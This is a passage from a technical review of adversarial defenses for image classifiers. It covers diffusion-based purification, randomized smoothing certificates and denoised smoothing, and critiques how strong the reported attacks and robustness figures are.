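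NADD's evaluation is nevertheless the most careful among these redesigns. Because NADD takes at most 38 steps, Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients, and they averaged 20 draws at each attack step. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with WideResNet-28-10, 200 steps of PGD left 59.52% accuracy on 512 images and AutoAttack left 71.09%. The PGD figure is the better estimate because AutoAttack's early stopping makes it a poor test of a random defense, though Nguyen and colleagues emphasize that the AutoAttack figure beats adversarial training. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, leaving 81.03% accuracy to PGD's 85.30%. Nguyen and colleagues do not say how they score an image that the classifier labels correctly on only some draws.

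NADD's main claimed result is 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. Lee and Kim's earlier gradual schedule reached 42.15%, but that was against 20 steps of PGD, so the comparison does not establish a two-point improvement. The gain in speed is clearer, since NADD purifies an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds on an H100, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 for the gradual schedule.

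Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, vary the noise within each image instead. They observe that attacks mostly change high frequencies, the fine detail in a picture, where natural images have little content. MANI-Pure splits an image's frequencies into bands, measures the average strength M_i of each and assigns it the weight

w_i = 1 / (M_i^γ + ε₀)

where γ controls how strongly the weights differ and ε₀ prevents division by zero. Weak bands therefore get large weights. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map W with one value per pixel, and the purifier multiplies its Gaussian noise by that map.

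Huang and colleagues intend the last step to put more noise into the high frequencies, but as written it cannot. Multiplying independent noise values by a fixed map makes some pixels noisier than others, but on average the noise remains equally strong at every frequency. The purifier would have to apply the weights to the frequency components of the noise instead.

MANI-Pure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 91.02% under PGD and 92.19% under AutoAttack, with the image-and-text model CLIP as the classifier. PGD used only ten steps with ten draws each, and AutoAttack was the standard version, which does not average over draws. The same PGD attack left DiffPure with 85.55% accuracy, one point below its clean accuracy, while longer attacks through the purifier have reduced DiffPure to about 46% with other classifiers. CLIP is unlikely to explain the difference, because its accuracy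 under attack was only 2.15% without a purifier. The attack is evidently too weak to measure any purifier's robustness. Much of MANI-Pure's score also comes from an earlier method it incorporates, FreqPure, which scored 90.17% under PGD on its own.

Among other designs, SSNI adapts the amount of noise to each input, and DCDefense varies it across regions of the image. Both did worse than DiffPure in the transfer tests above. SSNI had the highest clean accuracy of all the purifiers, 97.8%, but let through more perturbations than any other diffusion purifier. An adaptive rule that adds too little noise to many attacked images would explain both results.

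### Training the denoiser on adversarial images

A standard diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise and never sees an adversarial perturbation. Liu and colleagues' remedy, Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), alternates between an attack and a training step:

1. Add noise and a perturbation to a training image, reconstruct the image with a single call to the diffusion model, and pass the result to a fixed classifier.
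2. Adjust the perturbation to increase the classifier's error.
3. Reshape the perturbation so that its values are distributed like Gaussian noise, keeping their rank order.
4. Train the diffusion model to recover the clean image.

The reshaping is necessary because diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise. Liu and colleagues report that ADDT improves robustness across several purifiers, datasets and attacks. The adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) also retrains the denoiser, so that it learns a path from noised adversarial images back to clean ones.

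ADDT follows directly from the finding that ordinary denoisers remove well-designed perturbations poorly, and it could help even if the attacker knows the noise. But it needs a classifier and a way of generating perturbations, which weakens the original case for purification. Its robustness may therefore depend on how closely later attacks resemble those used in training.

### One-step purification

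*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) introduces OSCP, a purifier designed mainly for speed. OSCP starts from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that works on a compressed version of each picture. Distillation trains a copy of the model to turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single call, using training images that contain adversarial perturbations as well as Gaussian noise. Because purifying in a single call tends to blur or alter the picture, OSCP also guides the result with an outline of the input from a standard edge detector. Purifying one ImageNet image takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure on the same GPU.

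Lei and colleagues report 74.19% accuracy for OSCP on ImageNet with ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at 4/255. Their attack formula uses only the classifier's loss, so the attack does not target the purifier. In the same test DiffPure scored 73.02%, although Nie and colleagues had measured 40.93% with gradients through the purifier. In a similar test against PGD, one-step purification without the adversarial training or the outline scored 72.4%, and the full system scored 75.0%. The 74.19% is therefore weak evidence that OSCP's particular design improves robustness.

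Lei and colleagues also ran Diff-PGD, an attack that does go through the purifier, for ten steps at 8/255. OSCP kept 59.0% accuracy with ResNet-50 and 34.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 53.8% and 16.6% for DiffPure. This attack also looks weak, since Lee and Kim had brought DiffPure down to 38.71% with half the budget. Lei and colleagues did not average over random draws because, they said, their model is deterministic. The network is, but OSCP adds random noise to every input first, so averaging would still make sense.

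OSCP should be much easier to test properly than DiffPure, because an attacker has to differentiate through one denoising call instead of a hundred or more. This makes it practical to use exact gradients, hundreds of attack steps and many random draws.

### The diffusion model as the classifier

In 2023 Chen and colleagues proposed removing the separate classifier altogether. Some diffusion models take a class label as an extra input, and such a model should predict the noise in a picture of a cat more accurately when the label is "cat". The classifier therefore adds noise to the image, predicts that noise once for every possible label and chooses the label with the smallest average error:

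ŷ = argmin_y E_{t,ε} ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

The rule approximates Bayes' theorem. When all classes are equally common, the most probable label is the one under which the image is most probable, and a diffusion model's training error bounds that probability.

The basic version has no long denoising chain. Its network calls are independent, so exact gradients need less memory, and vanishing gradients are less of a concern. It still samples noise, so an evaluator has to average over draws and state what counts as a success. The compute grows with the number of classes, so an ImageNet image takes about a hundred times as much as a CIFAR-10 image, even before accounting for its larger size.

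### Comparison with adversarial training

The table lists the main claims for the redesigned purifiers, all for ℓ∞ budgets.

| Purifier | Dataset and budget | Claimed robust accuracy (%) | Attack | Draws averaged per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 59.52 | PGD, 200 steps, full gradients | 20 |
| NADD | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.23 | AutoAttack, full gradients | 20 |
| MANI-Pure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.02 | PGD, 10 steps | 10 |
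| MANI-Pure | ImageNet, 4/255 | 67.30 | PGD, 10 steps | 10 |
| OSCP | ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.19 | AutoAttack on the classifier alone | none |
| OSCP | ImageNet, 8/255 | 59.0 | Diff-PGD, 10 steps | none |

Only the NADD results come from attacks strong enough for a meaningful comparison with adversarial training. Huang and colleagues tested two recent models from the RobustBench leaderboard on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their strongest attacks reduced the models' accuracy to 69.76% and 68.85%, roughly ten points above NADD. On ImageNet at 4/255, Lei and colleagues cite 59.64% for an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, about 15 points above NADD. Nguyen and colleagues call NADD's 44.23% a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the adversarially trained models in their table date from 2019 to 2021, and the best of them reaches only 39.11%.

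Huang and colleagues similarly claim first place on RobustBench for MANI-Pure, although the leaderboard excludes defenses that draw random noise. A score of 92.19% from a weak attack on a purifier is not comparable to the leaderboard's scores.

Differences between classifiers also complicate the comparison. ConvNeXt-L is a much larger and newer network than the ResNet-50 that many purification papers use, so part of its lead comes from the network itself. With the same WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training leads NADD by 63.38% to 59.52% under the ℓ∞ budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, NADD leads by 81.03% to 78.80% when the lower result is used for each defense. The ℓ2 lead is close to the sampling error for 512 images, and a stronger attack on the purifier could reverse it.

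Nguyen and colleagues point out that adversarial training prepares for the same type of budget that the test uses, so the comparison favours it if a defender expects several kinds of attack. But an adversarially trained network classifies an image in a single pass, whereas a purifier can add seconds per image. Diffusion models can also help without this delay. Liu and colleagues note that recent adversarial training uses them to generate additional training images.

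## Randomized smoothing and the first denoisers for fixed classifiers, 2019 to 2021

The robustness figures for purifiers all depend on the attacks used to measure them. Randomized smoothing instead takes a vote over a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an image and yields a certificate that holds regardless of the attack method.

Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method under the name PixelDP and proved a first guarantee using inequalities from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of data protection. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee, but both were weaker than the vote's actual robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius, and later work on denoised smoothing relies on their theorem.

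### The smoothing theorem

Take any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the label that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = argmax_c P[ f(x + ε) = c ], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose that f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g still answers A after any perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

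R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. All the other labels together have probability at most 1 − p_A, so a bound on the top label alone is enough, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, a label predicted for 90% of the noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.32, and one predicted for 99% has 0.58.

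The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size and can be randomized. It guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within the certified radius, so a wrong prediction can also have a large radius.

The formula does not include the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues argue that smoothing can still benefit from higher resolution, because a large image stays recognizable under noise that would obscure a small one, which allows a larger σ.

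### Why a half-space is the worst case

When an attacker moves the image from x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with label A can't change much. The proof finds the largest possible drop in this share by considering all classifiers that give label A to a share p_A of the original cloud and finding the one whose share drops the most when the cloud moves.

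At any point z, the ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original's is proportional to exp(δᵀz/σ²), so it depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier gives label A to the points where this ratio is lowest, because the shifted cloud has the fewest copies there relative to the original. Those points form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.

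Only the distance along δ now matters. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x, and the attack moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to it. The share of copies with label A is then

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.25 leaves label A with at least 61% of the copies, while one of length 0.5 could leave it with only 24%.

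Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B changes its answer. A real network is rarely this worst case, so its true radius may be larger than the certified one. For a linear classifier with two classes, the two radii are always equal.

### Sampling, failure probability and abstention

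Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate A.
2. Classify n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many receive label A.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound for p_A. The calculation uses the binomial distribution and gives a bound above the true p_A with probability at most α.
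4. If the bound exceeds one half, return A and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the most common label in a sample may lead partly by chance. Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability α to 0.001, so for each image there is at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius within which g is not robust. Other values of α changed certified accuracy very little.

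Classifying an image takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it. When classifying, the system abstains unless the most common label leads the runner-up by more than chance would explain. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, classifying an image with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while certifying one with 100,000 took 110 seconds. The abstention rate was 12% with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

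An attacker can also exploit abstention. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can't change the label g would return, but it can make the top two labels almost equally likely, and a vote over a limited number of copies will then often abstain.

### The ceiling on the certified radius

Even if f labels all n noisy copies correctly, a finite sample can't prove that p_A is 1. If p_A were α^(1/n), all n copies would still receive label A with probability α. The lower bound on p_A therefore can't exceed α^(1/n), and the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this maximum radius for α = 0.001.

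| Draws, all labelled A | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

Going from 10,000 draws to 100,000 raises the largest certifiable radius by only a fifth. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, a radius of 4σ needs about 218,000 draws, although they say it needs about 100,000.

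Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes images harder to classify. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 classifier on 500 ImageNet images, with the best σ for each radius. For scale, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by eight steps each.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
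| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19 | 44 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

The original paper lists σ = 0.50 for radius 2.0. This must be an error, because σ = 0.50 with 100,000 samples can't certify a radius above 1.9. Carlini and colleagues list the same 19% with a clean accuracy of 44%, which belongs to σ = 1.00.

These results come from three smoothed classifiers, and a user has to choose one. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) argue in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that no single σ performs well at both small and large radii, because the best value varies widely from image to image.

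### Denoising for an unchanged classifier

The theorem holds for any classifier, but the radius is useful only if f usually classifies noisy images correctly. Ordinary classifiers do not, because they are trained on clean photographs. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has a typical length of about 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues certify. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a certified accuracy of 4% at that radius.

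Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier itself on noisy images, with a separate classifier for each σ. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, instead left the classifier alone and trained a denoiser D to go in front of it:

g(x) = argmax_c P[ f(D(x + ε)) = c ]

The denoiser and the classifier together count as one classifier, so the theorem applies without any change.

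The denoiser resembles a purifier but has an easier task. A purifier has to disable a perturbation that an attacker designed to survive it, while this denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender added. The vote and the theorem provide the protection against the attacker, so a poor denoiser lowers certified accuracy but can't make a certificate false.

Salman and colleagues trained standard convolutional denoisers, one for each noise level, with two objectives. The first is the mean squared error between the denoised image and the original:

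L_MSE = E ‖D(x + ε) − x‖²

This rewards a close match in every pixel, whether or not the pixel matters for the label. The stability objective instead rewards the denoiser when the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one:

L_stab = E[ CE( F(D(x + ε)), f(x) ) ]

F gives the classifier's probabilities for all labels, f(x) is the label it predicts for the clean image, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The target is the classifier's own prediction, so the training images don't need labels. Using the true labels instead worked about equally well.

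On CIFAR-10, training the denoiser with the stability objective from the start gave the best certified accuracy. This took too much computation on ImageNet, so Salman and colleagues first trained the denoiser there with squared error and then fine-tuned it for stability. Fine-tuning left strange artifacts in the images but raised certified accuracy, so a denoiser that produces better-looking images does not necessarily help the classifier more.

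The stability objective needs gradients through the classifier, which a user of someone else's model can't compute. For this black-box case, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser with surrogate classifiers, hoping it would also work with the real one. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with ResNet-50, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | Radius 0.25 (%) | Radius 0.5 (%) | Radius 1.0 (%) | Radius 1.5 (%) |
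|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoiser trained with surrogates | 48 | 31 | 12 | 4 |
| Denoiser trained with the real classifier | 50 | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 62 | 52 | 39 | 29 |

The last row gives Salman and colleagues' figure for the method of Cohen and colleagues, who had themselves reported 49% at radius 0.5. By either figure, the denoiser achieves more than half the certified accuracy that training the classifier does at that radius, but a much smaller share at larger radii. Using 10,000 draws per image instead of 100,000 lowered the denoisers' results somewhat, but more draws would not make up a difference of 16 points or more.

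On CIFAR-10, the denoiser trained with the real classifier came much closer, with 41% against 45% at radius 0.5. The one trained with surrogates reached only 20%, even though Salman and colleagues used up to 14 of them. On ImageNet, a single surrogate was enough to come within two points. The ImageNet surrogates were smaller networks from the same family as the ResNet-50 they stood in for, which may have made transfer easier.

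### Commercial vision services

Salman and colleagues also applied their method to image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are not public. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they made 100 copies with added noise (σ = 0.25), denoised them and sent them to each service. They treated the label with the highest confidence as the service's answer. Denoising raised certified accuracy for all four services. Denoisers fine-tuned with surrogate classifiers generally did best, although the surrogates had no connection to the services.

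The experiment shows that a customer can obtain certificates for a model they can't inspect, but the certified radii are small. With 100 draws and the usual failure probability, the radius can't exceed 0.38, even if every answer is correct. Salman and colleagues chose 100 draws because of their budget, and found on Azure that 1,000 gave higher certified accuracy. A customer would have to send that many queries for every image, and repeat them whenever the provider changed the model.

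### One score network for every noise level

Salman and colleagues had to train a new denoiser for each σ. Lee (2021), in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*, replaced them with a single score network, the type of model on which diffusion purifiers also rely. The network s takes the noise level as an input, and one call to it denoises an image y:

x̂ = y + σ² · s(y; σ)

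This is the one-shot estimate of a diffusion model, written for noise that does not shrink the image. Lee proves that with a perfect score network, it is the best possible denoiser in mean squared error. In principle, then, Lee's network approximates the same denoiser as one trained with the first of Salman and colleagues' objectives, so any improvement has to come from the network and its training. Lee found that training on many noise levels at once gave higher certified accuracy than training on one.

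On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Lee's certified accuracy was 41% at radius 0.5, 24% at radius 1.0 and 11% at radius 1.5. Salman and colleagues had reached 33%, 14% and 6% with denoisers trained through the classifier. Lee trained the network without a classifier, so the closer comparison at radius 0.5 is with Salman and colleagues' black-box result of 31%, which is ten points lower.

On CIFAR-10, Lee's method was ahead by four points at radius 0.25 and by one at 0.5, level at 0.75 and 1.0, and behind by 6% to 13% at 1.5. It may have fallen behind at 1.5 because one-shot estimates are blurry at high noise levels, whereas a denoiser trained with the classifier can keep whatever helps to identify the class.

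Lee also tried denoising in many steps, each of which moves the image towards more probable images while keeping it consistent with the noisy input. Unlike the one-step formula, this also works for Laplace and uniform noise. Smoothing with either noise certifies ℓ1 budgets, which limit the total size of all pixel changes.

Lee presented the method at a workshop, and Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, credit it as the first to connect diffusion models with randomized smoothing. The underlying idea appeared slightly earlier in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (Saremi and Srivastava, 2020), which combined smoothing with a network that learns the energy of noisy images. The score is the negative gradient of that energy. Carlini and colleagues think Lee's gains were small because the diffusion models available at the time were not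 good enough.

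## Certificates from off-the-shelf diffusion models, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, a month after DiffPure appeared, Carlini and colleagues tried denoised smoothing with much better diffusion models than Lee had used. They trained no models for their main results. A public diffusion model removes the smoothing noise, a public classifier labels the result, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues turns the vote over many noisy copies into a certified radius. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from 41% with Lee's score network to 71.1%.

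### Matching the noise to a timestep

Smoothing and diffusion models add Gaussian noise in slightly different ways. Smoothing adds noise δ of standard deviation σ to the image as it stands. A diffusion model expects an image that has shrunk by a factor √α_t and carries noise of variance 1 − α_t. Multiplying x + δ by √α_t shrinks the image correctly and leaves noise of variance α_tσ². The two kinds of noisy image therefore match when

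σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or equivalently α_t = 1/(1 + σ²)

Since α_t falls steadily as t grows, a simple search finds the right timestep. The whole method then has five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the timestep t that matches σ and multiply the noisy image by √α_t.
3. Call the diffusion model once and compute its one-shot estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify that estimate.
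5. Repeat thousands of times and calculate the radius from the vote, as in ordinary smoothing.

Pixel scale is easy to get wrong because smoothing papers give σ and the radius for pixel values between 0 and 1, while diffusion models work on values between −1 and 1, where every distance doubles. A σ of 0.25 is therefore 0.5 for the diffusion model, which gives α_t = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The program multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, or 0.89, and the network has to remove noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. Without the doubling, α_t would be 0.94 and the network would be set to remove about half the noise actually present. Carlini and colleagues get the same result by certifying on the larger scale and halving the radius.

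On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, α_t drops to 0.8 at about step 145 of 1,000, close to the step 150 that DiffPure uses on ImageNet. A σ of 1.0 gives an α_t of 0.2, which the schedule reaches at about step 400.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter transformer classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. They certified 1,000 random test images with 10,000 draws each. The last column gives the best result they list for a model trained specifically for smoothing.

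| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Best specially trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 57.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 77.1 | 54.3 | 44.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 77.1 | 38.1 | 39.8 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 60.0 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 60.0 | 13.1 | 23.4 |

The method gains 14 points at radius 0.5 and 10 at 1.0, but loses 10 at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues claim that it beats specially trained models up to radius 2.0, but DRT, a method for training ensembles, is slightly ahead in their table at 1.5 and 2.0, though both differences are within sampling error.

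They suspect that the method falls behind at large radii because the diffusion model adds false details to very noisy images, and these details suggest the wrong class. Their smaller number of draws also makes large radii harder to certify. With σ = 1.0 and 10,000 draws, an image can be certified at radius 3.0 only if at most three draws give a wrong label. The 100,000 draws that Cohen and colleagues used would allow about 100 wrong labels, a rate more than three times as high.

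On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model had 50 million parameters and the classifier was a vision transformer (ViT) with 87 million. Carlini and colleagues ran the tests on the whole test set, with 100,000 draws per image. BEiT and the ViT had both been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection, while most of the specially trained models had no such pretraining. To measure that advantage, Carlini and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. They also tried fine-tuning both classifiers on denoised images.

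| System | Extra data | Radius 0.25 (%) | Radius 0.5 (%) | Radius 0.75 (%) | Radius 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser + ViT | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Denoiser + fine-tuned ViT | yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Denoiser + Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Denoiser + fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Best specially trained model | no | 71.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
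| Best specially trained model | yes | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |

Without fine-tuning, the ViT leads the Wide-ResNet by five to seven points. Fine-tuning almost closes that gap, so the extra data seems to help mainly by making the classifier tolerate imperfectly denoised images. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet also beats the specially trained models at radii 0.25 and 0.5 without any external images, but they still do better at radii of 0.75 and above. Once fine-tuned, the Wide-ResNet is no longer an off-the-shelf classifier.

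Extra data matters on ImageNet too. In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran the same one-step method with σ = 0.25 and measured 76% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 with BEiT, but 67% with a Wide-ResNet trained on ImageNet alone. Salman and colleagues and Lee had both used a ResNet-50, so part of the 30-point improvement over Lee comes from the classifier.

### One denoising step or many

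Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers are more accurate on images denoised in a single step than in many, even though diffusion models normally produce their best pictures in many steps. DiffPure relies on multi-step denoising. In Carlini and colleagues' examples with σ = 1.0, the one-step images are blurry but mostly faithful to the original, while the multi-step images are sharp and realistic but sometimes show a different object. Each step of multi-step denoising adds fresh noise, which destroys some of the remaining information about the original, and the network replaces it with generated detail.

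Suppose a noisy image could equally well have come from any of several photographs, 70% of them dogs and 30% cats. A perfect step-by-step sampler would turn it into a cat 30% of the time, and the classifier would be right to call the result a cat. The one-shot estimate is a blurry average of all the candidates and is the same on every run, so the classifier may recognize it as a dog each time. Carlini and colleagues write that the full process pushes part of the classification task onto the denoiser.

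Taking many steps does not have to lower accuracy, however. Carlini and colleagues also tried EDM, a sampler that adds no noise along the way and makes 35 network calls in 18 steps. The table gives the accuracy of the unchanged CIFAR-10 classifiers on noised and denoised images.

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 (%) | σ = 0.5 (%) | σ = 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | one-shot | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
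| Wide-ResNet | EDM | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT | one-shot | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT | EDM | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

This suggests that the added noise, rather than the number of steps, causes the problem. The Wide-ResNet gains far more than the ViT, probably because it was trained only on sharp images and is less accurate on blurry ones. A certificate based on EDM would need 35 times as many denoising calls. These figures measure accuracy, not certified radii.

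If a single call is enough, it is less obvious why a diffusion model should beat Salman and colleagues' earlier denoisers, each trained for one noise level. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the noise used in training. The table shows the ViT's accuracy after one-shot denoising with some of them.

| Noise levels in training | σ = 0.25 (%) | σ = 0.5 (%) | σ = 1.0 (%) |
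|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level used in the test | 79.0 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| Every level from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| The full range of a diffusion model | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A network trained on many noise levels removes noise at each level better than one trained on that level alone, as Lee had found with a score network. The full-range model outperforms the single-level models by about 12 points at σ = 0.5, nine at 1.0 and between six and seven at 0.25.

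### Voting inside each noisy copy

DensePure returns to step-by-step denoising and uses voting to deal with the detail that the diffusion model invents. For each noisy copy of the input, it runs the reverse process 40 times with different random numbers, classifies the 40 results and keeps the most common label. That label counts as one vote in the usual certification.

Xiao and colleagues justify the extra vote by working out what an ideal reverse process produces. Starting from a noisy input x_a, it returns a clean image x with probability density

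p(x | x_a) ∝ p(x) · exp( −‖x − x_a‖² / (2σ²) )

where p(x) is the density of natural images. Images that are both common and close to the input are the most likely results. If most of this probability belongs to images of the right class, a vote over enough runs will find that class even though a single run often misses it.

The inner vote can change the radius substantially. If 70% of the reverse runs on each noisy copy give the right label, then without the vote p_A is 0.7 and the radius is 0.52σ. A majority vote over 40 runs raises p_A to about 0.994 and the radius to about 2.5σ. If only 30% of runs are right and the others agree on one wrong label, voting makes the error nearly certain. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, observed both effects on 250 ImageNet images. At σ = 1.5, going from one run to five raised DensePure's certified accuracy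 at radius 0 from 40.0% to 45.6%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 58.0% to 55.2%.

Xiao and colleagues used the same ImageNet models as Carlini and colleagues and ran the one-shot method again for comparison.

| ℓ2 radius | One-shot, original figures (%) | One-shot, rerun (%) | DensePure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 77.8 |
| 1.0 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 67.0 |
| 1.5 | 38.1 | 47.0 | 54.6 |
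| 2.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 42.2 |
| 3.0 | 13.1 | 19.0 | 25.8 |

The rerun of the one-shot method gives the fairer comparison, and DensePure scores seven points higher on average. But the rerun and original one-shot figures differ by up to nine points, so results from different papers are hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, where the rerun scored below the original, DensePure's 76.6% at radius 0.25 is almost three points above the rerun but no better than the original 76.7%. Its 37.4% at radius 1.0 is higher than both.

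The certificate is sound because the smoothing theorem allows the base classifier to be random. The 40 reverse runs and their vote are part of that classifier, and the outer noise still has a fixed σ. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the inputs an idealized purifier returns to the right class can form many separate regions. Together these regions may be larger than a single ball, but the certified radius does not use this result.

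Each reverse run takes ten steps, so DensePure needs 400 network calls for every noisy copy. More denoising steps raised certified accuracy when the inner vote was used but lowered it when the vote was removed. A version with ten runs of two steps each used less compute and still gave useful certificates.

### Adding noise back after denoising

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, put the extra computation into the classifier, which runs much faster than the diffusion model. They timed the one-shot method on an ImageNet picture with 10,000 noisy copies and a ResNet-50, and the diffusion model took 553 seconds while the classifier took 11. At that speed, DensePure's 400 diffusion-model calls per copy would take the same machine about two and a half days, while ten extra classifications of each copy would add less than two minutes.

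DiffSmooth denoises each copy once, then makes several versions of the result by adding weaker noise. It averages the classifier's confidence over these versions and takes the top label as that copy's vote. The classifier must already tolerate noise, for example through training with the method of Cohen and colleagues or with SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training to that method.

The added noise helps because a classifier trained on noisy images performs less well on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, feeding denoised images directly into a noise-trained ResNet-110 gave 55.0% certified accuracy. SmoothAdv without a denoiser reached 63.2%, and DiffSmooth raised this to 65.6%. At radius 1.0, the corresponding figures were 37.4%, 39.4% and 43.6%. All six figures are for models trained with extra data. Without extra data, DiffSmooth raised SmoothAdv's certified accuracy from 57.2% to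 62.8% at radius 0.5 and from 37.6% to 41.2% at radius 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues report that certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 36.0% to 53.0% at radius 1.5, but only from 42.2% to 48.2% at radius 1.0. Certified accuracy can't increase with the radius, so the 53.0% and 48.2% must come from different classifiers, unless there is a misprint. They tested BEiT as well as ResNet-50, and the larger model probably accounts for some of the 53.0%.

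DiffSmooth's theorems about purified images need strong assumptions, including a limit on the size of the score, but its certificates do not depend on those theorems. The certification procedure treats the denoiser, the local noise and the classifier as one random base classifier, adds outer noise with a fixed σ, and applies the standard formula. Shpilevskiy and colleagues object that DiffSmooth relies on much stronger assumptions than ordinary smoothing and call this risky against an attacker, but their objection applies only to the explanation of why DiffSmooth works.

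### Certifying the diffusion classifier

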